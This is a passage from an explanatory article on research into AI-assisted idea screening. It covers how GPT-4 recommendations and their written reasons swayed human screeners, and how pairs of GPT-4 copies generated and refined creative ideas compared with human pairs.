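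The screeners used a checklist with both objective and subjective criteria. Lane and colleagues randomly varied the help the screeners received. For some entries, screeners worked without AI. For others, they saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, with or without written reasons.

Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without it. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective grounds, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. Reasons made no significant difference when the grounds were objective.

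Following the AI more often would make sense if its recommendations were good. Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel, but the results differ between versions of their analysis. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,002 decisions and found that people decided better with either kind of AI help than alone. In the 2026 revision that De Freitas and colleagues describe, only recommendations without reasons helped. The safer conclusion is that adding reasons did not improve decisions, because both versions found this using the same basic design.

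Some of the extra rejections that the AI's reasons prompted were mistakes. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that screeners who saw the reasons rejected more entries that the panel would have passed, and overruled the AI less often when it was wrong. A convincing argument from an LLM is therefore weak evidence that its recommendation is right.

For a curator looking for one outstanding idea, rejecting a good candidate is a worse mistake than passing a poor one, because the next round's judge can still reject the poor one, while a rejected idea is usually never reconsidered. Lane and colleagues also found signs that written reasons may increase the rejection of unconventional entries with high potential, which matter most to a company searching for something new.

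De Freitas and colleagues recommend leaving out the AI's reasons when people screen ideas. Without them, though, a screener can't spot a recommendation that rests on a factual mistake, such as overlooking that a project already has a prototype. A compromise would be to show reasons only for objective criteria. In the earlier analysis by Lane and colleagues, screeners who engaged more with the AI's objective reasons for failing an entry were more likely to overrule it, which suggests that some of them were checking. But they chose how much to engage, so the reasons may not have caused the checking.

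The expert panel is also an imperfect standard, because its members judged written entries and nobody yet knows which projects would have improved people's health. Bare recommendations brought screeners closer to what a group of experts would have decided, which is valuable to an organisation that can't afford to have experts read every entry.

### Pairs of AI systems

A person still decides in all these arrangements. In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) left people out until the ideas were finished. They had GPT-4 solve three problems: improving the food in a staff cafeteria, dealing with disruptive office parties and getting society to save water.

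In one condition, one copy of GPT-4 proposed an idea of 50 to 100 words. A second copy scored the idea's creativity from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the first copy revised it until the score reached 10. This took about four exchanges on average. In another condition, both copies proposed and criticised ideas in turn. In a third, a single copy wrote one idea without revising it. For comparison, 102 pairs of people recruited through a British university discussed the same problems in an online chat in December 2023. Trained human judges rated all 1,212 ideas.

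Both kinds of AI pair produced more creative and more novel ideas than the human pairs on all three problems. Their ideas were also more creative than those from the single copy of GPT-4 on the cafeteria and water problems, but not on the party problem. The results for usefulness were mixed. The pair with separate roles produced the most useful ideas for saving water, while on the party problem only the single copy's ideas were significantly more useful than people's.

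The experiment had no human curator and no condition in which people worked with AI, so it can't show whether an AI evaluator could replace a human one. The evaluator received one idea at a time and sent it back for changes rather than choosing from a pool, so the experiment tested revision more than selection. It gave every idea full marks in the end, so it is also unclear whether it could tell good ideas from bad. Giving one copy of the model the job of evaluator made no significant difference to creativity on the cafeteria and party problems, which suggests that most of the benefit came from making several attempts at the same idea.

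Human pairs are also a fairly weak comparison, since people tend to produce more good ideas when they work separately. The people in this experiment had 40 minutes for three problems and no special knowledge of any of them. But GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one might widen the gap.

Luan and colleagues did not measure how similar the AI pairs' ideas were to one another. When Terwiesch and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o to make product ideas bolder, the pool became less varied, so a company that runs the same loop 100 times may get polished versions of only a few ideas.

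To find out whether AI can replace the curator, researchers would need to have a person and an AI judge each choose from the same pool, and have the person also choose from the AI judge's shortlist. Other people would then rate all three sets without knowing who chose them. Si and colleagues came closest to this test when they compared hand-picked research ideas with ones that Claude had ranked, but they had only one curator and used a model from 2024.
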